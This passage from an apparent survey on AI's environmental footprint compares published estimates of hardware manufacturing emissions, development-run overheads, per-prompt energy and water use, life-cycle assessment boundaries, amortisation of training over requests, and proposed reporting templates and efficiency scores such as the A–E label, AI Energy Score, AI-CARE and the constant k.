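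In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025) published the first manufacturing footprint of a specialised AI chip, covering five versions of Google's TPU. They combined Google's design and supplier data with a detailed model of a chip factory, and measured the power draw of the machines in Google's data centres. Embodied emissions ranged from 386 to 1,101 kg per chip, including transport and the chip's share of the host computer and building.

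Over an assumed six-year life, these embodied emissions make up 9 to 11 per cent of each chip's location-based total and 20 to 26 per cent of its market-based total. For the newest version, the TPU v6e, the share would be nearly 60 per cent if carbon-free power covered 90 per cent of Google's consumption hour by hour. The example run's share is lower partly because its GPUs draw 850 watts each, including the host, while the TPU v6e draws 272 watts on average, a figure that includes idle chips.

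Schneider and colleagues exclude racks, network equipment and separate storage. Google also keeps some inputs secret, including the size of its newer chips, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

Nvidia's figures have a narrower scope, covering raw materials through the finished board but not the host server, use or disposal. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kg for a board with eight GPUs, or 164 kg per GPU. For the newer B200, Nvidia gives 2,274 kg per board, or 284 kg per GPU. Both assessments date from 2025 and had third-party reviews, according to Nvidia (2025).

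| Source | Chip | Emissions per chip | Included besides the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues | A100 | about 460 kg | Share of the server |
| Schneider and colleagues | Five TPUs | 386 to 1,101 kg | Share of host, transport and building |
| Nvidia | H100 | 164 kg | Share of the eight-GPU board |
| Nvidia | B200 | 284 kg | Share of the eight-GPU board |
| Léobet and colleagues | H100 | 514 kg | Share of the server |

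The two H100 figures are consistent, because Léobet and colleagues took Nvidia's 164 kg and added 350 kg for a quarter of a four-GPU server, giving 514 kg. The example run's 250 kg per GPU is therefore on the low side. At 514 kg per GPU, the run's embodied emissions would be about 225 kg instead of 110 kg.

Nvidia also publishes embodied emissions of 0.66 grams per 10¹⁸ operations for the H100 board and 0.50 grams for the B200. These values match its board totals only if the GPUs run nonstop for four years at their highest advertised 16-bit speed, which ordinary training cannot reach. At the H100 rate, the example run's share would be about 14 kg. Allocating the same 164 kg per GPU by GPU-hours gives 72 kg, five times as much. GPU-hours are a safer basis because they require no guess about speed.

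### Mistral's assessment

The fullest disclosure by a commercial developer is Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, published on 22 July 2025. The French company assessed its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, France's ecological transition agency. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the work. The study uses location-based emissions and includes cooling and hardware manufacture as well as the electricity for GPUs and other processors. It follows a French method for "frugal AI" and, according to Mistral, complies with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's product standard and international life-cycle assessment standards.

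| | Mistral Large 2, to January 2025 | One 400-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO2e | 1.14 g CO2e |
| Water consumed | 281,000 cubic metres | 45 mL |
| Materials | 660 kg antimony equivalent | 0.16 mg antimony equivalent |

The last row gives metal and mineral depletion as the equivalent amount of antimony, a scarce element. By Mistral's conversion factor for gold, 660 kg of antimony is equivalent to extracting about 280 kg of gold. Outsiders can also estimate this impact. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) calculates both metal depletion and carbon for published models from estimates of their training time and hardware.

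Mistral describes the larger totals both as the footprint of training and as the footprint "after 18 months of usage". The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* took them to cover training and 18 months of operation, but Mistral released the model in July 2024, only about six months before the cut-off date. Readers therefore cannot use the 20,400 tonnes as a training footprint or compare it directly with Meta's figures for Llama.

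The ratios of water use and material depletion to emissions also differ between the two columns. The model's totals come to about 14 litres of water per kilogram of CO2e, while a single answer comes to 39. Material depletion per kilogram of CO2e is about four times as high for an answer. Cleaner electricity for the machines that serve users would explain both gaps, but Mistral does not say which grids supplied the power. It also does not publish the electricity use or GPU-hours readers would need to recalculate the totals.

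The hardware component is also uncertain. Mistral AI acknowledges that it had to approximate the footprint of making GPUs, which is a significant part of the total. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4 calls on Nvidia and other suppliers to release better data.

Mistral reports 45 millilitres of water per answer, over 170 times the 0.26 millilitres Google reports for a median Gemini prompt. Much of that gap may come from what each company counted. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, notes that Google included only on-site cooling water, while Mistral included the whole life cycle. In Li and colleagues' estimate for GPT-3, cooling accounts for 2.2 of the 16.9 millilitres per request.

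### A disclosure that readers can check

In January 2026 Léobet and colleagues completed a similar assessment for Lucie 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its training took 574,564 GPU-hours on Jean Zay's H100s and emitted 21.1 tonnes, or 36.7 grams per GPU-hour. Electricity accounts for 54 per cent of this and equipment for most of the rest, while refrigerant leaks and diesel add small amounts. The hardware share is high because the French grid emitted only 21.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, even though Léobet and colleagues spread the emissions from making the servers over ten years, including four of lighter use.

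They also include storage, power supply and cooling equipment, which together caused almost twice as much carbon to be emitted in manufacture as the servers and GPUs. Using their annual equipment emissions for the example run would give about 240 kg instead of 110 kg.

Léobet and colleagues overestimated Lucie's on-site water use. They assigned it 5 per cent of the Jean Zay supercomputer's water, or 76 cubic metres, because it used about 5 per cent of the GPU-hours on the H100 machines. But those machines use less than half of Jean Zay's electricity, so allocating the water by electricity use gives about 36 cubic metres. Their headline figure also omits off-site water, which would add roughly 450 cubic metres at the 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour they cite for French electricity.

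Readers can find and correct this error because the paper lists its inputs. Mistral's statement leaves out most of its own. Léobet and colleagues also list what they excluded, including failed runs and the building, and say the study has not had the formal outside review described in the international standards.

### Details to report

Mozafari recommends that papers give the processor's model, number and memory type, and the source and version of the life-cycle data. Memory deserves a place on the list because it is the largest component of both Nvidia footprints, at 42 per cent for the H100 board and 49 per cent for the B200. The host computer matters too. Its memory tripled between Google's TPU v5e and v6e, which Schneider and colleagues give as the main reason that manufacturing emissions per chip nearly doubled. A paper also needs to state the assumed lifetime and the share of that time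 in use. For the example run, the entry could read:

> Cooling consumed 13,056 L of water on site (WUE of 1.0 L/kWh, operator's annual average), and electricity generation consumed about 47,000 L off site (3 L/kWh, grid average). Training used 64 Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, in eight-GPU servers. Hardware manufacture adds about 110 kg CO2e, assuming 250 kg per GPU (including its share of the server) and four years of continuous use. This estimate excludes storage, network equipment and the building.

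A real entry would also name the region, describe the servers' processors and memory, and cite the source of each factor.

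## Which runs and life-cycle stages are counted

The figures for the example run so far cover one successful training run. Most projects also use computing before and after that run, and the decision about how much of it to include can change a footprint far more than measurement error does. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper from Amazon, compare four totals for the open model BLOOM:

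| What the total includes | Emissions |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the GPUs' work in the final run | 24.7 tonnes |
| The above, plus idle machines and shared equipment | 39.3 tonnes |
| The above, plus hardware manufacture | 50.5 tonnes |
| The above, plus experiments, failed runs and evaluation | 123.8 tonnes |

The total with the widest scope is five times the one with the narrowest. By comparison, the usual energy tools were mostly within 40 per cent of the socket meter's reading in Fischer's tests.

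### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final run, a laboratory trains small versions of the model, compares settings and data mixtures, and restarts failed jobs. Papers usually leave this work out. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) published what they believe was the first estimate of its environmental impact for large language models. They studied the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which have 20 million to 13 billion active parameters. For each run, they logged the power drawn by one server's GPUs at sub-second intervals, scaled it up to all the servers, and applied the data centre's PUE and the carbon intensity of its electricity.

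| | Electricity | Emissions | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development (813 runs) | 459 MWh | 159 tonnes | 843 cubic metres |
| Final training runs | 913 MWh | 312 tonnes | 1,921 cubic metres |
| Hardware manufacture | – | 22 tonnes | 5 cubic metres |

Development added about 50 per cent to the emissions of the final runs, so it accounted for about a third of the total. Later papers often misquote this share as half, including one by Bashir and colleagues and a follow-up by two of the original researchers.

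The split between final runs and development also depends on what counts as a final run. Morrison and colleagues counted six models as final runs that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Counting those six as development would raise the amount that development adds to the final runs from 50 to 66 per cent.

Adding 50 per cent for experiments raises the example run's total from 15,360 to 23,040 GPU-hours, and its location-based emissions from 6.3 to about 9.4 tonnes. This assumes that the experiments drew as much power per GPU-hour as the final run. The legal count of training compute would stay the same, since it excludes such experiments.

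For a language model with several stages of training, 50 per cent is now probably too low an estimate of development's share. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) studied Olmo 3, the institute's next generation of models, which has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Development took 82 per cent of the 8.3 million GPU-hours and 81 per cent of the GPUs' electricity, so reporting only the final runs would understate the footprint about fivefold. They attribute the larger share to the number of training stages, since each one needs its own experiments. Development accounted for 68.5 per cent of the computing in pre-training, the long first stage on general text, and over 91 per cent in every later stage.

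A model of a new kind can need far more experiments. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, studied Moshi, a model that holds spoken conversations. The French laboratory Kyutai gave them logs of 3,534 training runs, plus totals for the text model on which Moshi builds. The project took about 3 million GPU-hours, of which the final runs were a tiny part:

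| Activity | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Design and tuning, including abandoned ideas | 71% |
| Ablation studies and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 3.9% |
| Final training | under 4% |

In an ablation study, researchers train versions of a model with one feature removed or changed to find out how much that feature matters. Kyutai ran most of its ablation studies after finishing the final model, and they took about three times as much computing as the final training.

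Applied to the example run, these projects give very different totals:

| Project | Whole project ÷ final runs | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 2025 study | 1.5 | 9.4 tonnes |
| Olmo 3, without synthetic data | 5.3 | 33 tonnes |
| Moshi's text model | 6.5 | 41 tonnes |
| Moshi as a whole | at least 25 | at least 157 tonnes |

The last row is a poor guide to an ordinary language model like the example, partly because Kyutai was building something new. Kyutai was also a new laboratory, so nearly all the experiments behind Moshi belong to the Moshi project. An established laboratory reuses what it learned from earlier models, and no rule determines whether those older experiments belong in the new footprint. A low multiplier can therefore result either from efficient research or from starting the count late.

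Comparing the totals is risky too. Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes is 8.6 times the 493 tonnes for the earlier OLMo models. But for Olmo 3, Morrison, Smith and Strubell multiplied the GPUs' power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, while the 2025 study of the earlier models counted only the GPUs. Applying the same factor to the earlier models would raise their total to about 840 tonnes and lower the ratio to about five.

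Laboratories can keep the necessary records without much work, because recording only the larger runs would still capture most of their footprint. In the Moshi logs, runs of more than about one GPU-month (730 GPU-hours) made up 13 per cent of all runs but used 89 per cent of the computing. Morrison, Smith and Strubell suggest that developers who cannot give details should at least publish a multiplier, such as a statement that development used five times as much computing as the final run.

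### Data preparation and later training

For Olmo 3, the institute generated and filtered synthetic data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee. This took 4.9 million GPU-hours, over three times as many as the final training runs, though each processor drew about a third as much power as an H100. The work emitted an estimated 675 tonnes, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs. The estimate is rough because it uses the overhead and carbon intensity of the institute's data centre in Texas rather than Frontier's.

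Collecting and cleaning ordinary data also uses electricity, which researchers have rarely measured. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 works on AI's environmental impact, found only five that covered data preparation. It suggests metering the processors that clean the data, estimating network energy from the volume transferred, and recording storage in terabyte-hours.

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions or to reason through problems. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generated many answers to each problem, software checked them, and training favoured the correct ones. The answers averaged over 10,000 tokens, and generating them took 87 per cent of the electricity for this version's own training stages. For the larger model, those stages used 98 megawatt-hours, compared with 5.7 for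 the version that only follows instructions. Both amounts are small next to the 1,515 megawatt-hours for their shared base model, but they exclude the experiments, which increase the electricity use of these stages more than tenfold.

### Building on someone else's model

Many researchers fine-tune a base model that another group has published, which means they train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Their own computing may be modest, but the result depends on the much larger original training run.

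If several papers each count that run, it is double counted, as happens with teacher models in distillation. Suppose ten papers each fine-tune the example model for 100 GPU-hours. The original training and the fine-tuning together take 16,360 GPU-hours. If all ten papers and the paper that introduced the model include the original run, their totals add up to 169,960 GPU-hours. If none of them includes it, the totals add up to only 1,000.

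Bashir and colleagues describe three possible rules for reporting the footprint of training a model that others reuse. The original developer could report it, while everyone else reports only what they added. The developer could instead publish an amount for each download or request, which users would add to their own figures. Or each user could declare a fraction of the training footprint and explain how they chose it. No rule has become standard. Dividing the footprint by use is especially hard for open models, because nobody knows their total use.

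For research papers, the first rule is the most practical. The ten papers would each report 100 GPU-hours and name the base model. They could also list the base model's published footprint on a separate line, so that readers see it without counting it twice.

Such a rule still leaves the combined footprint of all the adapted models unknown, because few of their makers report anything. Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives*, propose a voluntary system called Data and Impact Accounting. Each published model would carry a short record of its computing, carbon emissions and water use, the model it came from, and the main models made from it. Tracking software would fill in much of the record. A public registry, perhaps on a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, would add up the records for each family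 of models. Makers of adapted models would report only the additional computing, to avoid double counting.

Raza and colleagues make a sound case for a registry, but their main example exaggerates the problem. They cite 146 documented derivatives of Llama 3, each needing between 1 and 500 GPU-hours, and conclude that together these reach 0.5 to 3 times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. Even at 500 GPU-hours each, 146 derivatives come to 73,000 GPU-hours, or about 1 per cent of the original training. Reaching half would take 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. That many may exist, since most adapted models are undocumented, but nobody has counted the computing behind them. The prediction that redundant computing would fall by 15 to 30 per cent once people can see which models already exist is also a guess.

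### Evaluation and deployment

A footprint should include evaluation, which uses electricity even though it doesn't train the model. The legal count excludes it. In the Moshi project, the evaluations run periodically during training took 10 per cent of the compute, not counting the text model. For a paper that introduces a new test and trains no model, evaluation may be the whole footprint.

Deployment is harder to include because it mostly happens after publication, and often on other people's machines. The most detailed measurement from a large provider is Google's. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, estimated the electricity for a median text prompt to the Gemini assistant in May 2025:

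| Component | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated that a narrower study, counting only the active chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres, would have given 0.10 watt-hours, less than half the full figure.

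Google uses a wide boundary for electricity, but its choices for carbon and water give lower figures than the alternatives. The company reports 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt, using a market-based factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its location-based factor of 345 grams would give about 0.09 grams. Google's water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt excludes water used by power stations. Adding that water at 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, as in the example run, would raise the figure to almost 1 millilitre.

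Differences in what companies count make comparisons between their figures unreliable. In *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment*, Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that Google's and OpenAI's figures are hard to compare because it is unclear what workloads they cover. They add that published estimates of water use differ by orders of magnitude partly because of how they treat off-site water. Google's paper nevertheless compares its water figure directly with Mistral's, which has a wider scope.

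Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours is also limited because it is a median. Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the model that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. This describes a typical prompt well, but a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so multiplying the figure by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the assistant's total consumption. The figure also goes out of date quickly, since Google says that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the preceding year.

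### Life-cycle assessment

Manufacturers have long faced the same boundary problems, and they usually address them with life-cycle assessment. The international standards ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 divide this method into four steps. The assessor first defines the purpose, the boundary and the functional unit, which is the quantity of useful output that the footprint refers to. The assessor then makes an inventory of everything that crosses the boundary, such as electricity, water and metals. The third step converts the inventory into impacts, such as global warming. In the fourth, the assessor examines which stages matter most and how much the result depends on uncertain data.

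Fernandez and colleagues argue that AI researchers should adopt this method because measuring only one stage can miss environmental impact that has moved to another. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it needs less compute to run, or build a reasoning model that needs less specialised training but writes much longer answers. The training footprint alone may make the small model look worse, and the reasoning model look better, than they are over their full life cycles.

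*From Cradle to Cloud* shows how far current practice is from this ideal. It sorted the 61 works, published between 2019 and 2025, by the stages they covered in substance:

| Stage | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Deployment and inference | 36 |
| Final training | 31 |
| Data-centre infrastructure | 25 |
| Hardware manufacture | 20 |
| Experimentation | 8 |
| Disposal of hardware | 8 |
| Data preparation | 5 |
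| Adaptation after training, such as fine-tuning | 0 |

The count for infrastructure overstates how well the field covers it, because most of those works only multiply electricity by a PUE and ignore the building's construction. The count of zero for adaptation is already out of date, since the Olmo 3 study appeared after the review's search ended.

A rough estimate of every life-cycle stage is the only way to find out which stage dominates a model's footprint. One objection to life-cycle assessment is that a single stage often dominates, so the others are not worth measuring. Fernandez and colleagues accept that one stage can dominate. By the companies' own figures, inference accounts for about 60 per cent of AI electricity use at Google and 70 per cent at Meta. But most research models never reach that scale, and for them training and experiments dominate.

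Critics also say that companies keep the necessary data secret. Fernandez and colleagues reply that assessors can fill gaps with averages and published estimates. This is enough to rank life-cycle stages roughly, but not to compare two models closely if most of the inputs are the same generic averages.

A full assessment is too much work for most papers, but the first step takes little effort and would prevent many of the misunderstandings described in this section. Under ISO 14044, as Bashir and colleagues explain, an assessor may exclude a process only if its contribution is negligible, typically below 1 per cent of energy or mass. Development runs exceed that threshold in every project described above.

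### Spreading training over later requests

Users of a model may want to know the full footprint of one request, including a share of the training. Calculating that share is called amortisation. In a simplified form of the formula in Fernandez and colleagues' paper:

emissions per request = inference + share of hardware manufacture + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime requests

If the example model and its experiments emitted 9.4 tonnes and the model answered 10 million requests, each request's share would be 0.94 grams. With 10 billion requests, it would be about 0.001 grams.

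Training's share of the emissions per request depends on how many requests the model serves over its lifetime. Bashir and colleagues illustrate this with a large commercial model whose training used 45,000 megawatt-hours. At 10 million requests a day, the final training run accounts for 94 per cent of the emissions per request. At 2.5 billion a day, it accounts for 6 per cent, or 25 per cent if experiments and hardware are also counted.

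Inference efficiency also affects how many requests it takes to match the emissions from training. Morrison and colleagues ran 2,400 sample prompts through OLMo 2 7B on one GPU and calculated that this would take about 1 billion requests if they arrived once a second, and 21 billion if they all arrived together and the GPU could process many at once.

A developer must also choose the functional unit. Requests are easy to count, but one may need a one-word reply and another a 4,000-token conversation. Tokens reflect the work better, though they do not apply to images or sound. Seconds of processor time apply to any kind of model and track electricity most closely, but they mean little to users and are hard to forecast. Bashir and colleagues recommend tokens for language models, with processor time as a second unit for comparisons.

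Developers can't know in advance how many requests a model will serve over its lifetime. The retired commercial models that Bashir and colleagues list were in service for between 13 and 25 months, and demand can change suddenly when a competitor releases a better model. Bashir and colleagues propose starting with a cautious forecast, revising it every quarter or year, and publishing a final figure when the model retires. If it retires early, the developer would spread the remaining emissions over the requests it served, so that an optimistic forecast could not leave part of the training emissions uncounted.

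Bashir and colleagues conclude that defensible choices can change the result by a factor of ten or more. Their largest estimate, over a hundredfold, multiplies factors of 5 for the boundary, 6 to 25 for the functional unit and 2 for the lifetime. The 25 comes from comparing different types of task. For one model, their evidence supports a factor of 6, which reduces the product to 60.

That is still far too much uncertainty for a headline figure. A research paper can avoid most of it by reporting the training and development totals without dividing them by the number of requests, alongside the measured energy per 1,000 output tokens. Anyone who later learns how many requests the model served can do the division.

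## Proposed reporting templates, field by field

Researchers have proposed several standard lists of what a paper should disclose, but they overlap less than one might expect. Some include results, such as kilograms of CO2e, while others include the inputs readers need to check those results.

### Five proposals compared

Software by Henderson and colleagues produces the oldest and most detailed record. It logs 13 kinds of information while an experiment runs, including the processors, start and end times, power draw, memory use and software versions.

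The carbon statement that the software generates reports electricity, emissions and a social cost of carbon, which is a dollar estimate of the long-term damage from the emissions. For Henderson and colleagues' own experiments, this was 38 cents, with a range from zero to 95 cents. At the same rate, the example run's 6.3 tonnes would have a social cost of about $300. The dollar figure is easy to grasp, but it depends on economic forecasts unrelated to the experiment.

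*Towards Climate Awareness in NLP Research* (Hershcovich, Webersinke and colleagues, 2022) proposes a much shorter form, designed for researchers who know little about their hardware. The minimum version of its "climate performance model card" has five fields: whether the model is public, how long the final training took, how long all experiments took, the power of the processors, and the location. An extended version adds the grid's carbon intensity and the emissions from the final model, from all experiments and from processing one example. It also has space for expected environmental benefits and comments.

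The card's simplicity makes its results less accurate. It has no field for electricity or PUE, and authors calculate emissions by multiplying running time by the hardware's rated power and the grid intensity. They may count only the GPUs, which for the example run gives 240 hours × 44.8 kilowatts × 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 4.3 tonnes, almost a third less than the full 6.3 tonnes. Hershcovich and colleagues accept such errors because they consider a rough figure better than none.

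The other three proposals date from 2026. Chiu's five items, described earlier, cover only electricity, carbon and location. Mozafari's "minimum dataset" is longer and has fields for hardware, energy, the grid, the workload and inference. McGinness and colleagues would make only one figure compulsory, the total mass of carbon dioxide emitted by a paper's methods and experiments. They print their own total, 2.49 kg, directly below their abstract.

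| Field | Henderson and colleagues | Hershcovich and colleagues | Chiu | Mozafari | McGinness and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processor models | Power only | No | Model, number, memory | No |
| GPU-hours | Start and end times | Running time | No | Running time, if applicable | No |
| Operations (FLOP) | No | No | No | FLOP or tokens | Optional |
| Electricity (kWh) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
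| PUE | Default of 1.58 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Region | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grid intensity | Yes | Extended card | Yes | Yes, with dates | No |
| Location-based emissions | Yes | Extended card | Yes | Yes | Total only, method open |
| Market-based emissions | No | No | No | No | No |
| Water | No | No | No | WUE, if available | No |
| Hardware manufacture | No | No | No | Source of the factor | No |
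| Boundary | All experiments | Final model and all experiments, separately | No | Training or inference | All experiments |
| Uncertainty | Spread across repeated runs | Comments | No | Measured or estimated | No |

All five proposals lead to an emissions figure, and four also identify the grid. None has a field for market-based emissions. Henderson and colleagues deliberately leave out clean energy contracts because a contract may cover power that a plant has not yet generated.

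The omission does little harm if the template defines emissions as electricity multiplied by grid intensity, as Chiu's does. McGinness and colleagues do not specify a method, so Meta could enter either 11,390 tonnes or zero for the Llama 3.1 models. A total is also hard to interpret on its own, since the example run's 6.3 tonnes could come from 15,667 kWh at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour or from about 313,000 kWh at 20 grams.

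Chiu's fields prevent that confusion and let readers check the emissions figure, which must equal energy times carbon intensity. But without the hardware, GPU-hours or number of operations, readers cannot judge whether 15,667 kWh is reasonable for the work.

Raza and colleagues propose a record for published models that shares only the grid information with the previous proposal. Its minimum fields are the hardware, number of devices, training time, estimation method, water use, grid intensity or region, and base model. They don't include electricity, PUE, or emissions. Together, the two proposals would make a nearly complete disclosure.

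Mozafari's list is the most complete of the five and the only one with fields for water and hardware manufacture. However, it has no separate field for experiments before the final run, and it includes a "mean utilization rate" without defining it. That could mean the share of the chip's peak speed or the share of time the chip was busy. *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026) uses both meanings. Authors should state which they mean.

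### Formats that software can read

Figures are hard to collect automatically from paragraphs in thousands of papers, so BoAmps' *Reporting of the AI's energy consumption* specifies a report in JSON, a structured text format, with sections for the algorithm, dataset, hardware and measurement. A checking program finds missing or misplaced entries, and another tool converts CodeCarbon's output into the format. The project also stores reports in an open database, where researchers can look up how much electricity similar tasks used.

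This purpose calls for more detail than a paper normally gives. The BoAmps guidelines recommend a separate report for each task, because a total for 10,000 predictions on images of various sizes is a poor guide to the energy used by a single prediction. They also standardize the spelling of free-text entries, since a search for "randomForest" would miss "Random forest".

BoAmps also has an optional calibration field that none of the five templates includes. Researchers measure the machine's power draw for a few minutes before and after the job to find its idle power. A workstation that draws 80 watts when idle and 380 watts during a ten-hour job uses 3.8 kWh in total, of which 0.8 kWh is idle consumption. If the machine was on only for this job, all 3.8 kWh belongs in the footprint. If someone else was already using it, the idle reading helps separate the job's consumption from what the machine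 would have used anyway.

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, lets developers report emissions more simply, in the metadata of a model card. They can also enter the source of the figure, the location, the hardware and whether the training was pre-training or fine-tuning. That last entry keeps readers from mistaking a short fine-tuning job for the training of a whole model. The metadata has no field for electricity. Emissions are recorded in grams, so a developer who entered the example run's emissions in kilograms would understate them a thousandfold.

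### Labels and single scores

Few readers know whether 6.3 tonnes is a lot for a training run, so some researchers have proposed grades and scores. Castaño (2023), in *Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, suggested two classifications, one for how developers report emissions and one for the model's carbon efficiency. Separating them is sensible because developers can report an inefficient model's emissions well. Most later proposals grade only efficiency, and they define it in different ways.

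#### The A to E label

Mozafari's calculator gives each workload a grade from A to E, like the energy label on a household appliance. It calculates emissions per billion operations for training, or per 1,000 tokens for inference, and compares the result with a reference set of published workloads. The cleanest 15 per cent get an A, the next 20 per cent a B, the middle 30 per cent a C, the next 20 per cent a D and the last 15 per cent an E.

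Dividing by operations rewards efficient hardware, well-tuned software and clean electricity. In one of Mozafari's examples, a laboratory switches to 16-bit arithmetic and loads its data faster, which cuts its electricity use from 5 to 3 kWh and raises its grade from C to B.

However, the training grade does not depend on how many operations the researchers used. If a better algorithm reached the same accuracy with half the operations, emissions would halve but the grade would stay the same. A laboratory that accidentally ran the whole training job twice would also keep its grade. But moving the example run to a grid that emits 20 grams per kilowatt-hour would cut its electricity emissions by 95 per cent, and probably improve the grade, without any change to the method.

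Mozafari's grades are hard to reconcile with the emissions per GPU-hour. The small laboratory and the university cluster both start with a C, although the cluster emits about 80 times as much per GPU-hour on the same type of GPU. The industrial run emits a fifth as much per GPU-hour as the cluster but gets a D. Differences in utilisation or workload type might explain some of this, but readers cannot check because the article omits the grade boundaries in grams and the operation counts.

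Rates like this can also distort decisions. *Reconciling Bottom-Up Metrics with Top-Down Reporting for Cloud Carbon Accounting* (2026) cites evidence that Software Carbon Intensity, an industry measure of emissions per unit of work, can create perverse incentives when people choose where to run a job and at what scale.

#### The AI Energy Score

Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* covers only inference. A model earns one to five stars for the GPU electricity it uses on 1,000 standard examples of a task, such as generating text or classifying images. The official tests all use H100 GPUs, so the developer's hardware and local grid do not affect the result. This makes the stars better for comparing models than a grade that depends on the grid.

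The stars do not reflect accuracy, so a model that gives poor answers but uses little electricity can get five. Text-generation models are compared only within three size classes, divided at 20 billion and 66 billion parameters. A model just above 20 billion parameters could therefore get five stars while using more electricity than a two-star model below that size. Hugging Face recalculates the ratings about every six months, so a paper that quotes one should give its date.

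Hugging Face describes two rules for awarding the stars. One divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal slices. The other ranks the models and gives each fifth a different number of stars. Suppose five models use 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 watt-hours. The model that uses 4 watt-hours gets five stars under the first rule but two under the second. A paper can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the watt-hours.

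#### The AI-CARE curve and score

*AI-CARE* (Santosh, Baride and Rizk, 2026) plots each model's accuracy against its emissions from training and inference. The models with the best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto frontier, where no other model in the comparison is both more accurate and lower in emissions. Readers can then decide how much of an increase in emissions a gain in accuracy justifies. On one image-recognition benchmark, deeper networks emitted several times as much as compact ones for a marginal gain in accuracy. However, the experiments trained every network for only ten passes through the data, which may put networks that improve more slowly at a disadvantage.

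For cases that require a single ranking, Santosh and colleagues also define a score:

score = α × performance + (1 − α) × (1 − emissions)

The tool first rescales both quantities so that the lowest value among the compared models becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weight α is normally 0.5. The tool calculates emissions at a fixed intensity of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the score does not depend on where the researchers work.

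It does depend on which other models they include. Suppose model X reaches 90 per cent accuracy and emits 10 kg, while model Y reaches 80 per cent and emits 2 kg. Adding a third model that nobody would choose determines which of them wins:

| Third model in the comparison | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 85% accuracy, 100 kg | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 40% accuracy, 5 kg | 0.50 | 0.90 |

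Adding a very wasteful model to the comparison makes the difference between 2 and 10 kg look small, which helps X, and adding a very inaccurate one does the same to the difference between 80 and 90 per cent, which helps Y. The plot is more reliable than the score because adding a poor model doesn't move the other points.

#### The training-efficiency constant k

McGinness and colleagues recommend a constant, k, that measures how quickly a model learns for a given cost. Its simplest form assumes that accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 100 per cent:

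A = 1 − e^(−kt)

A is the accuracy as a fraction, and t is the cost of training so far in operations, joules or grams of CO2. Rearranging gives 1 − A = e^(−kt). Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln(1 − A) = −kt, and therefore:

k = −ln(1 − A) ÷ t

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would make k negative for any accuracy between 0 and 100 per cent. With the sign restored, a model that reaches 90 per cent accuracy after emitting 10 kg has a k of 2.30 ÷ 10, or 0.23 per kg.

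This version can reward researchers for stopping too early. If the same model had already reached 80 per cent after 2 kg, stopping there would have given it a k of 0.80, three and a half times as high. McGinness and colleagues therefore add a ceiling, A_max, and an offset, t₀:

A = A_max × (1 − e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Their software fits all three numbers to the accuracies recorded during training. With the offset, the curve doesn't have to start at zero accuracy and zero resource use, a constraint that made the simpler version fit poorly.

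McGinness and colleagues tested k on three small tasks with two models each, using one desktop GPU for about an hour. In each pair, training the model with the higher k emitted less CO2. This evidence is encouraging but limited, and they say they do not know how well the method works for models that need more compute. A power law, another type of curve, fitted most of the data better, but they still prefer k because the power law describes training efficiency with two numbers, which are harder to compare.

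Even the improved k does not measure how accurate a model eventually becomes. Suppose one model has a ceiling of 60 per cent and a k of 3 per kg of CO2, and another has a ceiling of 95 per cent and a k of 0.5. With no offset, the second model passes the first one's ceiling after 2 kg and keeps improving. Papers should therefore report k and the ceiling together. They should also measure t in joules or operations, because a k based on CO2 would rise twentyfold if the same run moved from a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour to one that emits 20.

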